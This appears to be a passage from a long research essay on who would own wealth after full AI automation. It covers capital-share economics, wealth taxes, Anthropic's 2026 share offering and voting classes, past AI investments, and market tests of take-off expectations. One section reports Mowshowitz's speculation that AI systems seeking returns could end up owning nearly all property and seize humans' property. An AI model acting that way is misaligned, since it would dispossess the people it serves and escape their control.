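At today's pace of progress, current gaps don't give any company or country dominance. With a doubling every two months, which is near the initial pace Eth and Davidson expect from fully automated research, China's average lag would be serious, but American companies would still be competing with one another. One company or country gains an overwhelming advantage only in the last column, which assumes a doubling every two weeks for as long as the lead lasts. A seven-month lead would require 15 doublings, which may be more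 than software can provide before it reaches its limits.

The gaps may not stay the same length. They are measured between released models, and METR found that Anthropic's unreleased models were improving faster than its public record suggested. A company that uses its best model only for its own research could get further ahead without outsiders noticing. It would also give rivals less to copy. They currently catch up partly by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, and they can't do that without access to the better model.

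Computing power is much less evenly spread than model quality. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. Even if a follower obtained the leader's best model, it could run only a tenth as many copies with a tenth of the computing power. RAND's hardware loop can make this kind of lead permanent, and the follower would need years of building to close it.

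## Whether wealth would keep its share after full automation

A stake in the leading AI company, or in the hardware it runs on, secures little if the owner's share of the world's wealth later shrinks to nothing. In rich countries today, most income comes from wages. Capital, which includes machines, buildings and every other productive input except labour, has historically earned 20% to 40% of income. A person who owns nothing can therefore work, save and sometimes overtake people who inherited a fortune. If machines did all the work, almost all income would go to whoever owned the machines, and people who owned nothing would have no wages to save.

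In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated until a large war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

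### Hammers and robots

Piketty's prediction depends on how well capital can replace labour. Two inputs are gross complements if adding more of one lowers its share of income, and gross substitutes if adding more raises it. Trammell and Patel use a hammer as their example of a complement to labour. A carpenter with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich buy more hammers, the rent on each one drops sharply and the carpenter's labour becomes more valuable. A robot that needs no carpenter stays useful however many other robots there are, so robot owners can keep buying more without driving down their own income.

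The elasticity of substitution, which the growth models applied to research tasks, here measures how easily capital can replace labour. Capital and labour are complements when it is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Suppose capital earns a third of income and capital per worker doubles. At an elasticity of 0.5, capital's share falls to 20%. At an elasticity of 2, it rises to 41%, and after ten doublings it reaches 94%.

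Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. So when the rich saved more, they raised other people's wages and lowered the return on their own wealth. Full automation would remove this check on inequality. It would also end the main way poor countries catch up with rich ones, which is by giving underused workers better equipment.

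### How shares freeze or drift

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander summarises the blogger L Rudolf L's argument that AI would take over entrepreneurship as well as ordinary jobs. On this argument, everyone would have about equally good AI investment advice and would earn about the same return. The economy might grow enormously, but each person's share of the wealth would stay roughly where it was when AI took over, and people whose AI stock had soared just before then would stay at the top. Governments would also have less reason to redistribute. They look after their citizens partly because a strong economy needs educated and fairly free workers, and it would no longer need them once AI did the work.

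If every owner earns the same return *r* and reinvests the same fraction *s* of it, everyone's wealth grows by a factor of 1 + *sr* each year and nobody's share changes. But any lasting difference in *s* or *r* compounds. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and earn 100% a year, and one spends a tenth of the income while the other spends a hundredth. After 15 years, the second owner will have about twice as much as the first.

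| | Reinvests 90% | Reinvests 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Growth each year | 1.90-fold | 1.99-fold |
| Growth over 20 years | 376,000-fold | 949,000-fold |
| Share of the pair's wealth after 20 years | 28% | 72% |

The bigger spender is very rich, but their share of the pair's wealth has fallen from half to just over a quarter. At a 5% return, the same spending habits would give a split of 48% to 52% after 20 years, and reaching the split in the table would take about 215 years.

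Starting late reduces an investor's share even more than spending does. At a 100% annual return, money invested a year later ends up as half the share it would have been. Alexander imagines a thousandfold return in each of the first few years. Someone who saved $25,000 from a basic income would then have $25 million a year later, but someone who started with $1 billion would have $1 trillion, still 40,000 times as much.

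Trammell and Patel estimate that if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95. The scale runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it), and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They expect inequality to keep rising because people will save at different rates and earn different returns. Large investors can buy into private companies while these are growing fastest, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If two owners started with equal wealth and reinvested everything, one earning 100% a year and the other 90%, the first would be 2.8 times as rich as the second after 20 years.

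Who owns the wealth would also depend on attitudes to risk. Trammell and Patel argue that in the very long run, nearly everything would belong to people who invest roughly by the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If a bet is equally likely to triple the stake or lose it, a Kelly investor stakes a quarter of their wealth each round. Someone who stakes everything each round has higher expected wealth, but only about one chance in a thousand of having anything left after ten rounds. Trammell and Patel still advise people who aren't among the world's richest to take unusually large risks, because those people have no other hope of catching up, even though they will probably lose everything.

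### Whether wages would disappear

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would approach 100%. He sees two ways for wages to become negligible. Machines could be perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which people had even a comparative advantage, or capital could grow without limit, making wages tiny in comparison.

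Capital can grow without limit only if one more machine would earn enough to be worth building, however many already exist. Savers want a return of perhaps 3% to 5% a year for waiting. They also have to cover depreciation, which is higher when progress is fast because each new generation of chips makes the last one obsolete. If depreciation is 30% a year and savers want 3%, a new machine has to earn 33% a year. If a shortage of land or energy pushed the return below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital earning 70% or 80% of income.

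As Albrecht says, a high capital share needn't become a total one, but the point where accumulation stops may be far away. An economy in which capital doubles every year easily clears a 33% hurdle, and 20 such years are enough to produce the split in the table. If accumulation stopped early, an outsider's prospects would be much better, because people would still have wages to save, net returns would settle at a few per cent, and differences in saving rates would take centuries to matter.

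In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson gives another reason labour might keep some value. He thinks people will always want other people, as artists, podcasters and lovers, and will pay more for some work because a human did it. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture. Two centuries later 1% did, and most of the rest had jobs nobody in 1810 could have imagined.

Trammell and Patel's argument allows some human jobs to survive. It requires only that each human service have a machine-made alternative close enough that buyers don't shift their spending to the human version as machine-made goods become plentiful. Nobody can test this condition yet. But if machines do everything else, human performers can earn only what owners choose to spend on them, and owners who reinvest 99% of their income have only 1% left for all their spending.

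### Owning the wrong things

A patient owner can still hold the wrong assets. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the blogger Beren gives the example of Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, even in countries that industrialised peacefully. The new wealth came from factories, railways and other things that had barely existed before. Many industrialists started with a small loan and expanded out of their own profits, so they hardly needed the aristocrats' money. Diversification is a poor defence, because people can't buy shares in companies that don't exist yet or aren't open to outside investors.

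Beren's readers disagreed about the example of the European nobility. One pointed out that the nobility's heirs are still very rich on average, and another replied that this counts only the families that survived. A third thought owners would do much better than the aristocrats if their AI reliably served them, because it would build the new industries for them, whereas the aristocrats had to rely on industrialists who were building their own fortunes.

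Economists disagree about which assets would gain most. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect physical capital such as computers and robots to be the scarce input, since software can spread almost instantly to whatever hardware exists. In their model, the owners of that hardware eventually receive nearly all income. Trammell and Patel favour young private companies built around AI, though they note that the developers of past technologies usually earned less than the owners of the assets those technologies made more useful. They are more confident that owners of ordinary houses would lose, because a house contributes nothing to making computers, robots or energy. Real estate is about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans.

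Alexander would buy index funds, because IBM didn't get rich from the computer revolution, nor Yahoo from the internet. That is sensible for someone who can't judge individual companies, but it doesn't address Beren's point about private ones. Someone who owns hardware would have to keep reinvesting to maintain the value of their holdings, because at 30% depreciation a year, a chip loses about half its value in two years.

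### Whether anyone would honour the claim

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but finds several unstated premises hard to believe. Humanity must survive and keep owning most of the capital, people must invest sensibly even when AI far outmatches their own minds, and someone must enforce private property rights indefinitely, even over whole galaxies. If AI systems can own property, Mowshowitz expects them to end up with nearly all of it, because the highest returns would go to AIs instructed to seek them. AIs might also respect one another's property while seizing people's. Thompson also finds it odd that such capable AI would still be under human control and subject to the property law of 2025.

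Guive Assadi makes the opposite case in the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He proposes letting AIs own property, which would give them a reason to protect everyone's, because expropriating people might damage the capital markets that AIs rely on. People could then live entirely on investment income, even if AIs had no use for human labour. This protection depends on AIs believing that an attack on human owners would endanger their own holdings. Mowshowitz observes that rulers have often taken the property of rich but powerless groups while leaving other people's alone.

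Property wouldn't be safe even with obedient AI, because people also take it from one another. A commenter on Beren's essay lists the French royal family, the Ottoman caliphate and the Qing dynasty among those who lost everything as the world industrialised. Even a small annual risk of losing everything to a war, a revolution or a hostile government adds up. An owner who faces a 5% risk each year has a 36% chance of still owning anything after 20 years, and one who faces a 1% risk has an 82% chance.

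Capital would be harder to keep than to acquire, because an owner acquires it once but has to hold on to it every year afterwards. Votes or a board seat might protect the owner against other shareholders, but not against an AI or a government that had stopped recognising the owner's stake.

### Taxing wealth after AGI

Governments could also lawfully redistribute wealth, and Alexander thinks it quite likely that they would. Voters who tolerate billionaires today might be less tolerant of billionaires who live forever and don't work, particularly once economic growth no longer depended on private fortunes.

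In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood work out which taxes would make sense at two stages. In the first, AI has displaced most labour but people still do most of the consuming. Taxes on wages raise little, and taxes on the ordinary return to capital discourage investment, so they favour taxing consumption. They would also tax returns above what investors need in order to invest, such as monopoly profits. For existing owners, an unexpected consumption tax works like a levy on their wealth, because a tax that doubles the price of everything halves what that wealth can buy.

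In the second stage, AI systems own most of the capital and use a growing part of the output for their own purposes. A similar situation would arise if a few human owners already consumed all they wanted and reinvested the rest. Taxing human consumption would then miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood ask what share of the AI's capital people should take each year. In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%, however fast the capital grows. If people are less willing to put off consumption, faster growth justifies a higher rate. Korinek and Lockwood get 11% for capital that grows by 20% a year, and their formula gives 31% for capital that doubles every year.

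Even if capital returns 100% a year, a 4% annual levy leaves an owner after 20 years with only 44% of what they would have had in a country without it. Trammell and Patel, who think a steep global tax on capital is essentially the only way to contain inequality, therefore worry that capital would move to low-tax countries. Suppose investors hold equal amounts in two countries, one country raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. The low-tax country would hold twice as much capital as the high-tax one after around a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return.

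Albrecht objects that taxing capital would hurt workers for as long as people still have jobs. Savers who insist on a certain return after tax would fund fewer machines, so wages would fall even if every country imposed the same tax. The argument about wages is reasonable, but Trammell and Patel aim to limit inequality, and a government could use the revenue to compensate workers.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares a wealth tax with an income tax that funds a basic income, in a model where some households persistently earn higher returns than others. The wealth tax reduced the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to about 0.15, even though households hid some of their wealth and moved some abroad. The income tax left the coefficient almost unchanged. These results depend on the model's assumptions, especially about how much returns differ, and apply only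 to a country that owns its AI. When a country paid foreign companies for AI, foreigners gradually acquired about 70% of its capital in the main simulations, and a tax on residents' wealth would not cover that share.

### Cash or capital

The effect on shares also depends on whether a government pays out cash or capital. Suppose it takes 4% of everyone's capital each year, and all owners earn the same return and reinvest what they have left. If people receive cash and spend it, each owner's share of the total stays the same. If everyone instead receives an equal amount of capital and keeps it, each person's distance from the average, relative to that average, shrinks by 4% a year and halves in 17 years. Someone who started with 1,000 times the average would then have about 500 times.

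*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals for redistribution by how much control over capital they give citizens. A basic income gives them very little, because their only control is voting for the politicians who tax and regulate companies. A sovereign wealth fund holds shares for them, so the state can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves. As an extreme case, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen some physical machines with an off switch, so that people could withhold capital as strikers withhold labour.

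Control matters because people whose labour is worthless can't strike, and might be unable to make a state keep paying them. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already supports the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. But the people who pay for that support are mostly workers who expect to grow old and know they could fall ill. Owners of self-running factories might feel less solidarity. Growiec and colleagues judge that redistribution is most likely to last if it shares out the income from computers and robots, through either basic capital or a basic income funded by capital taxes.

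Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on the generosity of the rich. Alexander worries less about this in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He calls futures in which oligarchs capture everything a "tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and abundance for all. He jokes that the worst case in those futures is owning a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. If Alexander is right, people who only want to live comfortably don't need to buy anything now, though a stake would still matter to anyone who wanted a say in how people used the galaxies.

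Korinek and Lockwood recommend setting up sovereign wealth funds and basic capital before AI displaces most labour, along with windfall clauses, in which companies promise to share exceptional profits. If a government buys shares early, its stake grows along with other investors'. If it waits until capital doubles every year, it will have to tax owners who can shift most of their wealth abroad within a year or two.

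## What rich investors have been able to buy so far

Until November 2026, only large or well-connected investors could buy shares in a company whose whole business was building the most advanced AI. Anthropic's stock-market listing then let anyone with a brokerage account do so. The terms of the sale separate economic ownership from control more sharply than in almost any other large company.

### Anthropic's share offering

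Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its published range of $70 to $78. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion. About $1.9 billion of this went to selling shareholders, and the rest went to the company. Seven business partners bought another $26.0 billion of stock at the same price. The previous record for a listing was $86.2 billion, which SpaceX raised in June, according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026).

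ABC News' *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected up to 20% of the shares to go to ordinary investors, who get 5% to 10% in most listings. A few days before the sale, Dina reports, investors had ordered close to seven times the shares then on offer, so not everyone got what they asked for. If the banks had cut every order equally, someone who asked for $1 billion of shares would have received less than $200 million. That investor could have bought the rest once trading began, but at a higher price. The first trade was at $111.50, and the shares ended the day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026).

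Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | Full | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
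| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Limited matters only |

Someone who bought every Class A share would still have fewer votes than the founders. The founders alone can therefore decide whether to approve a sale of the company, and they can elect the directors the trust doesn't choose. The trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their job is to help it balance profit against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh that purpose against shareholders' interests.

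The founders' position may be stronger than it looks in the table. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and he expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely. The trust would take over only after enough founders had left.

### Partners with shares but no votes

The seven partners were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron and an investment arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. They received 313 million Class N shares, which have the same claim on Anthropic's profits as Class A shares. The partners can't vote with these shares, which generally gain votes only when a partner sells them to someone unaffiliated with it.

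Google had agreed to buy about $10 billion of the $26 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). If it took the full amount, the other six, including Broadcom, bought about $16 billion between them. The agreement limited how much of Anthropic Google could own, and Google would have received a note instead of shares for any part of the purchase above that limit. Google was on course to own 13.7% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. Amazon, which didn't take part in the private sale, was on course to own 14.7%.

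These companies have other ways to influence Anthropic. In the first nine months of 2026, 44% of its revenue came from sales through cloud companies' marketplaces, and it needs the partners' chips and data centres to train its models. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A late delivery from a supplier could hurt Anthropic more than any shareholder's vote. But the suppliers also depend on Anthropic, since few other customers place orders that large.

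Google also committed money in stages. Nolan (2026) reports that in April Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, paying $10 billion at once and making the other $30 billion conditional on milestones. An investor with a deal like that can buy more later without finding a willing seller, but only if Anthropic meets the milestones.

### What a billion dollars bought

At $83 a share, $1 billion bought about 12 million Anthropic shares. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) uses the amended prospectus to count about 13.1 billion shares after the offering, or 15.9 billion if staff receive all the stock they have been promised. Anthropic later sold 302 million more shares than it had planned in that prospectus, which raises the counts to about 13.4 billion and 16.2 billion. So $1 billion bought about 0.09% of the existing shares, or 0.074% of the total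 that includes all the promised staff stock.

It bought an even smaller part of the votes. Google and Amazon own more than a quarter of the shares, and theirs carry no ordinary votes. That leaves at most about 9.6 billion voting shares, which together carry 49.9% of the votes. Twelve million of those shares carry about 0.06% of all votes.

The *Financial Times*, cited by Dina, valued Anthropic at about $1.49 trillion on a "fully diluted" basis, which counts shares the company may still have to issue. This implies about 18 billion shares, more than Bot Mutiny's figures imply, and makes the $1 billion stake 0.067% of the company. Private companies usually quote their valuations on this basis, so it is the best one for comparing the offering with Anthropic's earlier funding rounds.

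| Date | Valuation including the new money | What $1 billion bought |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | 1.6% |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | 0.55% |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | 0.26% |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | 0.10% |
| November 2026 | $1.49 trillion | 0.067% |

An investor who waited from May to November 2026 got a stake about a third smaller for the same money. One who had waited since March 2025 got less than a twentieth of what the money would have bought then. Someone Anthropic invited to invest in its first round recalls that the round valued the company at about $1 billion. A 0.1% stake then cost about $1 million, a thousandth of its price in May 2026.

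But few people could have invested $1 billion in the earlier rounds. Anthropic raised only $3.5 billion in March 2025, so $1 billion would have bought more than a quarter of the round, and the company chose who took part. In the November 2026 offering, an investor could easily spend $1 billion but got very little of the company for it. Investors and partners together paid $119.5 billion for about 8% of Anthropic.

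The May investors' stakes shrank slightly when Anthropic issued new shares, but at the offer price they were still worth about 40% more than the investors had paid. That figure doesn't account for dilution from any shares Anthropic granted to staff in the meantime.

### Earlier deals

Other rich investors had put money into leading AI developers over the previous twelve years, on very different terms.

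| Investor and developer | Money and date | Economic share | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, DeepMind | About £400 million, 2014 | All of it | Full ownership |
| Elon Musk, OpenAI | Less than $45 million in gifts, from 2015 | None | Co-chair of the board until 2018 |
| Microsoft, OpenAI | About $13 billion, from 2019 | About 27% in October 2025 | No vote on the board, but a licence to the models |
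| FTX, Anthropic | $500 million, 2021 | About 8% | None |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi), Anthropic | About $500 million, 2024 | About 3% | None known |

**DeepMind.** Google is the only investor in the table that acquired lasting control, which it did by buying the whole company before most people thought AI was worth much. To keep some say over how Google would use their work, DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale, and later spent years negotiating for more independence. Google ended those talks in 2021 without granting it, and in 2023 merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. DeepMind's earlier backers, who included Musk and a fund run by the investor Peter Thiel, profited from the sale but kept no share in what DeepMind did afterwards. An early stake therefore doesn't secure a lasting share if a larger company buys out the owners.

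**Musk and OpenAI.** OpenAI began as a charity, so Musk's gifts bought no shares. By OpenAI's account, he asked in 2017 for majority ownership, control of the board and the post of chief executive in a planned for-profit company. The other founders refused. He then suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, and left the board in February 2018. Musk started a rival, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI the following year. In February 2025 he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the charity that controlled OpenAI, more than two thousand times what he had given it. The board turned them down. xAI, now part of SpaceX, did get Musk back into the contest, but he had to pay for computers and staff again.

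**Microsoft and OpenAI.** Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, roughly ten times what it had committed. Its original agreement left out the most valuable part of the future, because Microsoft's licence didn't cover AGI and OpenAI capped what its early investors could earn. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received uncapped ordinary shares and a licence until 2032 that includes models built after AGI. An independent panel now has to confirm any announcement that AGI has arrived.

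In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and told Microsoft only just beforehand. Microsoft had no formal way to intervene, but it supplied OpenAI's computers and could offer jobs to Altman and everyone who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Microsoft had influence because it could give the staff somewhere to work, so a fund with the same number of shares but no data centres could have done little.

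**FTX and Anthropic.** FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a large donor to AI safety work. Anthropic gave FTX non-voting shares and kept Bankman-Fried off its board. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 after using its customers' money for investments such as this one. Its administrators sold the stake in two parts in 2024, for $884 million and about $450 million, or about $1.3 billion in total. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* counts only the first sale. If later share issues had halved FTX's 8% holding by November 2026, it would still have been worth about $60 billion at the offer price.

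**Gulf state funds.** Mubadala, a fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, was the largest buyer of FTX's stake in Anthropic, spending about $500 million for a little over a third of it. Saudi investors were reportedly interested too, but Anthropic ruled them out on national security grounds, which shows that the company could refuse a buyer even in a bankruptcy sale.

Anthropic later became more willing to take money from the Gulf. In a leaked 2025 memo, Dario Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment there, and that he wanted it to be narrow and purely financial. Qatar's state fund joined the September 2025 round, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund set up to invest in AI, co-led the February 2026 round. MGX has also bought shares in two of Anthropic's competitors, OpenAI and xAI. None of these purchases is known to have included a board seat. The Gulf states have had to bargain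 separately for advanced chips, which they can't import in quantity without US government permission.

### Whether market prices already assume a fast take-off

If investors already expected a fast take-off, the price of AI shares would include most of the gain from it, leaving little for an outsider who bought in. If investors don't expect one, anyone who does can still buy the shares for less than they think they're worth.

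The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed in 2023 to look for the answer in interest rates, in work they later published as *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, since extra money will mean little to them by then. They would rather spend now, or borrow. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save either. Lenders would therefore demand higher rates whether investors expected AI to bring enormous wealth or extinction. In a standard model, the interest rate after inflation is

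*i* = ρ + θ*g* + *m*

Here ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of their consumption, θ measures how fast extra money loses value to them as they get richer, and *m* is the yearly chance that everyone dies. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1, growth is 2% and *m* is negligible, the rate is 3%. If growth were 19%, as in even a "slow" take-off by Christiano's definition, the rate would be 20%.

Investors who merely thought such an outcome possible should also demand higher yields. Suppose they see a one-in-three chance that in ten years they will be either dead or so rich that an extra dollar is worthless to them. A ten-year bond is then worth a third less to them, which adds about 4 percentage points to the yearly yield they should demand. A one-in-ten chance adds about 1 point.

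Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared countries and periods, and found that long-term interest rates after inflation tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth. Yet in early 2023, 30-year American government bonds yielded only about 1.5% after inflation. They concluded that markets didn't expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi made a more direct test in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which examined American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, when they should have risen if each release made investors expect an imminent transformation. In the standard model, the fall means that investors came to expect slower consumption growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. However, this kind of test measures only changes in expectations.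 An investor who already expected a great deal from AI would expect less after a disappointing release, so falling yields don't prove that investors expected little to begin with. There were also few releases to study, and other news moves bond prices too.

Interest rates also depend on how much people expect an extra dollar to be worth to them in the future. The standard argument assumes it will be worth little in a very rich world. But if shares of the future stay in proportion to wealth, as Trammell and Patel think they might, it could be worth a lot, because it would buy a larger share of everything that follows. Caleb Maresca modelled this case in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). In his model, AI does the work that people are now paid to do, and each household controls an amount of AI labour that depends on its wealth when the technology arrives.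 Using recent forecasts of that date, the model gives one-year interest rates of 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition for wealth. The low rates of recent years therefore also suggest that most investors weren't preparing for such a competition.

None of these tests isolates the speed of take-off. A long-term bond would yield more whether investors expected a gradual transformation that starts now or a sudden one in ten years.

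Share prices in 2026 are more informative about what investors expect of one company. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Investors valued the company at $1.49 trillion, about 22 times a year's revenue at that rate. To earn 10% a year, they would need it to be worth about $2.4 trillion in 2031. If it were then valued at 25 times profits, it would have to make about $96 billion a year, roughly a third more than JPMorgan Chase has been making. This would be extraordinary for a company that is now five years old, but a very successful software company could do it in an economy that otherwise looked much like today's.

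A fast take-off would justify a far higher price if shareholders could count on receiving the profits. An investor who saw a 1% chance of Anthropic becoming worth as much as all the world's physical capital, about $400 trillion, would value that chance alone at $4 trillion, before any discount for waiting. The actual price means that investors either think such an outcome very unlikely or doubt they would benefit much from it. They might expect competition to pass the gains on to customers or a government to take over the company, or they might doubt that property claims would last.

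The timing of price changes also suggests that expectations of take-off were not driving share prices. In the summer, Dina reports, investors expected a valuation of $2 trillion. Between early October and the offering, the Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies fell by 13%. In those same weeks, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward. Both should have raised share prices if expectations of take-off were driving them. But investors had other reasons to sell. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) mentions a change of leadership at Nvidia and public opposition to data centres. A faster take-off could also be a reason to sell, because it could make governments more likely to intervene.

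Anthropic's own rise looks more like a response to sales. Its valuation grew by 54% between May and November, while its revenue grew by 45% from the second quarter to the third. Buyers could read about the more radical possibility in the prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Buyers seem to have read this and still paid a price that makes sense without counting on AI to improve itself.

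### Bostrom's open investment proposal

Nick Bostrom thinks more people should be able to make purchases like these. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that private companies develop AGI and that individuals, funds and governments anywhere in the world be free to buy shares in them. Each company's host government would regulate it, help protect it from theft and sabotage, and commit to respecting foreign shareholders' property.

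Bostrom compares letting investors around the world own shares in AI companies with a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project and with an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. A national programme would give other countries nothing and might frighten them into racing or sabotage. An international laboratory would be fairer in principle, but governments would have to negotiate it from scratch, perhaps while AI was already improving rapidly. Investment could use the companies, shares and corporate law that already exist. A country that owned part of the leading developer would gain from its success and have less reason to attack it.

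At the November price, 1% of Anthropic cost about $15 billion, which many governments could afford. For most people in the world, even one share is a serious expense, so they would depend on their governments to invest for them. Bostrom's scheme also depends on the host government keeping its promise. That promise is least reliable in a fast take-off, when the government might see a chance at dominance and have only weeks to decide.

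Critics object most strongly to how open investment would benefit people who already own shares. Founders and early investors bought at a tiny fraction of today's price. If the world accepted their holdings as a fair basis for dividing the future, it would legitimise extreme wealth, and possibly extreme power, for a small group. Some critics add that this group has made a catastrophe more likely by speeding AI up, and that rewarding it would encourage others to do the same. The person who recalls the $1 billion valuation turned that investment down for fear of lending the company credibility. Under such a division, people who refused for reasons like this would get less of the future than people with fewer scruples.

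Defenders reply that people in ordinary economies get to keep investments they made under the existing rules, and that governments could still redistribute wealth. For example, governments could charge an extra 10% tax on gains above $1 trillion without making the shares worthless. This answers the complaint about wealth better than the one about power. Anthropic's founders can outvote everyone else without a large economic share, because their votes come from a share with no economic rights. Taxing their gains therefore wouldn't reduce their voting power.

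Open investment could also speed up the race, because money spent on newly issued shares pays for more chips. A government worried about this could buy only from existing shareholders, which gives the company no new cash. Its purchases would still push up the share price, so the company would get more for each share it issued next, but the effect would be slight for a small buyer in a large market.

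## How long the window would stay open at different speeds

The window opens when an outsider has seen enough evidence to act, and closes when money can no longer buy a lasting claim. These dates needn't coincide with the arrival of AGI and superintelligence.

### What opens and closes the window

Buyers need different amounts of evidence before they act. Someone who trusted benchmark trends in May 2026 could have invested in Anthropic at $965 billion, if the company had let them. Someone who waited for METR's report in November could buy two weeks later at $1.49 trillion. A cautious pension fund might want a developer to announce AGI first, and a legislature may wait until voters care. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, because they move so slowly.

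Rising share prices will probably close part of the window first, because the same money will buy a smaller stake. Anthropic's shares briefly fell below the $83 offer price in late November. On 30 November, when Amodei published a plan to slow AI down, they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Cheap shares could disappear early even in a slow take-off. Xu and Shulman, in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, argue that in such a take-off, investors would realise that AGI will eventually produce most output, and the market for it would then be worth a moderate fraction of the world's wealth. If the leading developers together were worth a tenth of the world's $400 trillion of physical capital, $1 billion would buy 0.0025% of them. In November, the same sum bought 0.067% of Anthropic.

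Developers could also stop selling shares. A private company whose AI earned enough to pay for its computers would not need investors. But holders of listed shares can still sell to one another, so Anthropic could no longer keep outsiders from investing this way.

Governments can close the window within days. On Sunday 17 February 2008, the British government announced that it would nationalise Northern Rock, a failing bank. Parliament passed the law by Thursday, and the state owned the bank on Friday. The shareholders eventually got nothing, because a valuer decided their shares had been worthless without public support. The owners of a thriving AI company would have a better case for compensation, but they would be making it after losing control of the company.

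The window also closes if one company or country gains a decisive strategic advantage. A leader without that advantage could still block outsiders. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that it might buy up scarce minerals and the best power station sites before others saw their importance, or file patents on an unprecedented scale.

### How long each route takes

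Ownership of American listed shares normally passes to the buyer one business day after the trade. The buyer's own procedures can take much longer, for instance if an investment committee meets only four times a year.

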